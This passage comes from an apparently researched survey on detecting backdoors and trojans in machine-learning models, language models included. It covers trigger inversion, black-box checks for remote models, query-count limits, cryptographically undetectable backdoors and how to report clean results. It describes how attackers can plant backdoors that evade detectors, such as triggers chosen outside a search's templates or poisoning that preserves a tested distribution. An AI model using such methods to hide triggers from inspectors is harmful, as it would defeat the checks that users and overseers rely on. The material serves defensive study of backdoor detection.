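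The evaluators then developed a subtler attack. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the question correctly before advertising a related fictional product. The advertisements varied with the question, so BAIT had no single output to reconstruct. A later round had 136 test models, but the report's table of trigger-inversion results has no score for that round. BAIT's developers say, however, that the method won both of the programme's language-model rounds.

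Reese and colleagues also compare trigger inversion with weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running it. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models. It does much worse on large, complex models, where a trojan's effect on the parameters becomes too small to detect. Trigger inversion needs far more computation but did better as the models grew.

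The results favour running a model over only reading its parameters, but they don't show that black-box inspection works as well as white-box inspection, because most of the programme's inversion methods used gradients and so needed the weights too. BAIT is an exception.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them, partly because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also report that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This suggests that planted backdoors are rare, or at least that the programme's detectors rarely find them.

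### Models available only through an interface

An organisation that uses a model through a remote service can't run Microsoft's scanner as published. If the service accepts an empty user turn, the organisation could still try getting the model to leak text, finding repeated strings and testing the candidates, because these steps need only the model's written answers. The ranking of candidates would be weaker without attention weights. Attention counts for a fifth of the ranking when the scanner looks for fixed outputs but three fifths when it looks for insecure code, so losing it would probably matter more for code.

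Other methods for remote models check individual conversations instead of the model. Reese and colleagues describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model to explain its reasoning and looks for a mismatch with the final answer. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoored models produce the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence, a possible warning sign when a service returns probabilities. As with image filters, neither signal appears until somebody sends the trigger.

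The best direct evidence for models available only through an interface is still BAIT's test on three older OpenAI models, in each of which the researchers had planted a short, fixed output. Evaluations from the second half of 2026 did not cover such models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection in Fine-Tuned Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies black-box detection, but on models whose weights are public, and the Harry Potter test used a model whose internals the researchers could read.

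## What a clean result cannot establish

If a detector finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that the test missed. How much a clean result is worth depends on which backdoors the test could have found.

### Counting random queries

The simplest test is to send random inputs and look for wrong answers. Suppose a share p of these inputs activates the backdoor. The probability that q independent queries all fail to activate it is (1 − p)^q, which is close to e^(−pq) when p is small. For a 95% chance of activating it at least once, this probability has to fall to 0.05, so the inspector needs about (ln 20)/p queries, or roughly 3/p.

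Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if each query has a probability p = 0.001 of triggering the trojan, an inspector needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Most inspectors could run that many. If p = 10⁻⁹, a 95% chance requires 3 billion queries, which would take about nine and a half years at ten queries a second.

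Even a small patch can be that rare. A 3 × 3 patch on a colour image sets 27 values. Suppose the backdoor only requires each value to be on the correct side of the midpoint between dark and bright. An image of random noise would meet this condition with probability 2⁻²⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹, so the inspector would need about 400 million queries.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises a triggered answer. A classifier that gets 5% of ordinary images wrong makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 queries, and one triggered answer would look like another mistake.

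A low p in testing doesn't mean the backdoor will rarely be active in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test on data with little snow and then sell to someone in a snowy region. An attacker can even put the trigger on every input they control.

### When a guided search does better

AEVA, B3D and DeBackdoor use the answers to earlier queries to choose later ones. This helps only if the model's answers change before the full trigger is present. Take the 27-value patch again, and suppose the inspector knows its position. If each correct value raises the target's score by itself, the inspector can settle the values one at a time, with at most two queries for each. If the score rises only when all three values of a pixel are correct, there are eight combinations to try for each of the nine pixels. In general, if k values have to be correct together before the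 score changes, the search takes at most (27/k) · 2ᵏ queries:

| Smallest piece that changes the score | Values in the piece | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One value | 1 | 54 |
| One pixel | 3 | 72 |
| One row of the patch | 9 | 1,536 |
| The whole patch | 27 | 134 million |

In the last case, the search is no better than trying every combination.

Detectors that look for small patches rely on such partial responses. Networks trained on poisoned data usually show them, which is why B3D reconstructed nine-pixel triggers as masks with an average size of 3.5. But these responses are a side effect of ordinary training, and attacks such as BELT remove most of them while the exact trigger still works.

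Srivastava analyses the case in which a model's answers are identical to a safe model's unless the full trigger is present. The proof uses a family of models in which every query, however it is chosen, has the same probability p of hitting the trigger, so the chance that any of q queries hits it is at most pq. With p = 10⁻⁹, a four-template DeBackdoor search on a ten-class model, which makes 8 million queries, would succeed at most 0.8% of the time. This is a worst case, and Srivastava leaves open whether guided search does better on particular kinds of model. Published tests show that it does better on ordinary patch backdoors.

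On average, the triggers in this proof are as rare in the attacker's inputs as in the inspector's. For a backdoor to be useful, the attacker must be able to produce a trigger at will while the inspector can't find one, and cryptography can provide this asymmetry.

### Backdoors that no efficient query-only test can detect

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester with query access can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, which plays the same role as the length of an encryption key. It can tell the models apart if its true-positive rate differs noticeably from its false-positive rate. An efficient detector that flags 5% of clean models would also flag about 5% of models with such a backdoor, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

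*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

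This holds even for an inspector who can query both models, so comparing the suspect with a trusted copy wouldn't help. More clean examples wouldn't help either, because the two models give the same answers on them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved that a related result holds for a class of deep networks even when the inspector has all the weights.

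The theorem shows that some backdoors evade every efficient query-only test, but it doesn't imply that common ones do. In most published attacks, the attacker poisons some of the data and the model is then trained normally, so the attacker has little control over how the network responds to partial or approximate triggers. To plant an undetectable backdoor, an attacker must control the finished model and design the backdoor to be hidden. A detector is therefore more informative to a buyer who worries about contaminated public data than to one who distrusts the company that trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

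They also propose reducing the harm without detecting the trojan. The buyer adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's outputs, so that small changes have little effect. This takes only a few queries per input, but the buyer needs to know roughly how much the attacker will alter an input. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

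### What a guarantee has to assume

Detection faces obstacles besides limited computing power. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) allow the detector unlimited computation and ask what it could guarantee. In their setup, a fair coin flip decides whether the training data are clean or partly poisoned. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples, then guesses whether the training data were poisoned. Its risk is the probability of a wrong guess, which is the average of its false-positive rate and its miss rate. Random guessing has a risk of 1/2. A guarantee is an upper limit on the risk that holds for every combination of clean data and attack on an agreed list.

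Suppose the list contains every combination in which the clean and poisoned data differ by at least a fixed amount. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, even if it sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. The same limit therefore applies to an inspector who can only send queries.

With finitely many possible inputs, a guarantee requires a training set of at least roughly

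√(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, α is the permitted risk, and β is the largest permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this comes to 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. The real training set has 50,000.

An example helps explain the square root. Suppose every possible image is equally common in the clean data, while the attacker draws poisoned images from a secret thousandth of them. The two distributions are almost completely different, but nobody without the secret can tell a poisoned image from a clean one. The difference shows only when images start to repeat. As in the birthday problem, this takes about as many draws as the square root of the number of images in the secret set.

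No real dataset or attacker looks like this, so the theorem is weak evidence that ordinary backdoors are hard to detect. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. The theorem does imply that a guarantee requires an assumption about the clean data, the clean models or the attack.

Other theoretical work also needs such assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features unless one knows something about the structure of the training data. Its detection method has guarantees only under the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender a full description of the model and the easier task of deciding whether a given input is a trigger. It still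 needs the assumption that the attacker's method works for a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide it too easily.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector with an explicit guarantee. The detector makes many copies of one image from each class, adds random noise to each copy, and records what share of each image's copies gets each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and takes the largest average as the model's score. In a four-class model whose noisy copies all keep their labels, the score is 0.25. If a backdoor for the fourth class attracts 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three, the score is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55. To set the threshold, the inspector trains several clean models with the suspect's architecture on a small clean dataset and scores them the same way.

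Detection is certain if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the images, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and s is the threshold. π measures how well the trigger withstands noise. It is the lowest share, across the images, of noisy copies that still get the target label after the attacker adds the trigger. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

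If σ is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the guarantee covers triggers with Δ up to about 1.4 when π is 0.99, but only up to about 0.5 when π is 0.7. A white 3 × 3 patch on a mid-grey colour image has a Δ of 2.6, which exceeds both limits. The guarantee is therefore more likely to cover faint triggers that withstand noise, because these change the model's outputs close to clean images, where the inspector looks.

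Xiang and colleagues tested random-pattern triggers with Δ up to 0.75 and success rates above 90%. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered 98% of the attacks and the method detected 98%, with a false-positive rate of 6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the guarantee covered only 40% and the method detected 72%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. The guarantee doesn't apply to models with several triggers or several target classes.

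### Can an inspector find a trigger that must exist?

Popovic and colleagues argue that a backdoored model has, by definition, a trigger with a high success rate, so an inspector can search for one. Such a trigger must exist, but an inspector may be unable to find it.

The models that Goldwasser and colleagues describe have a trigger for every input, and no efficient search will find one. An attacker can also evade a search without cryptography. DeBackdoor searches a list of templates, so an attacker who knows the list can choose a trigger outside it.

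Pichler and colleagues built a small example of an attacker who adapts to a known test. Their detector examined two-dimensional data along a single direction and checked whether the values had the expected distribution. The attacker, who knew the direction, moved the poisoned points and swapped their labels without changing this distribution. Poisoning half of the 150 examples moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm. Pichler and colleagues argue that researchers should always let the attacker move last, because an attacker can study a published defence while the defender usually can't study the attack.

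The two positions apply to different attackers. A thorough search that finds nothing is strong evidence that a model is clean if the attacker used a standard attack, but very weak evidence if the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the search. An inspector rarely knows which kind of attacker to expect, so a clean result offers only limited reassurance.

Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor. The detector catches 92% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is close to AEVA's performance on CIFAR-10. A clean result would lower that chance to 0.9%. But if half of all attackers use backdoors that the detector can't distinguish from clean models, the same result lowers it only to 5.7%. Covering more kinds of attack would then help much more than catching every backdoor from the other half of attackers, which would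 lower the chance only to 5.3%.

### How to word a negative result

A report of a clean result should state what access the inspector had, which clean data the test used, which types of trigger it covered and how many queries it sent. It should also identify the exact version of the model, because a supplier can replace the model behind a remote service after the test.

A clean result from random testing supports only an upper limit on p, the fraction of random inputs that meet the trigger condition. If 10,000 random inputs produce no triggered answer, and the inspector would have recognised one, then the condition is unlikely to hold for more than 0.03% of such inputs. This limit does not apply to inputs that an attacker has chosen.

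For a trigger search, the report should give the highest success rate found as well as the threshold. Best results of 94% and 20% both fall below a 95% threshold, but 94% calls for further investigation. An inspector who can train models should also plant known triggers in them and report how many the same search finds. Even finding 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true detection rate of 86% for triggers of that kind.

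For a DeBackdoor search on a ten-class model, the finding might read:

> The search found no trigger that sends images of all classes to one label with a smoothed success rate above 95%. The highest rate was 41%. The inspector had access to class scores and used 32 clean images and 8 million queries to search all ten labels. The search covered solid patches of up to 5 × 5 pixels, blended patterns of up to 10% strength, warps with grids of 3 to 6 points per side, and faint fixed noise. It did not cover backdoors that affect only one source class, or other types of trigger.
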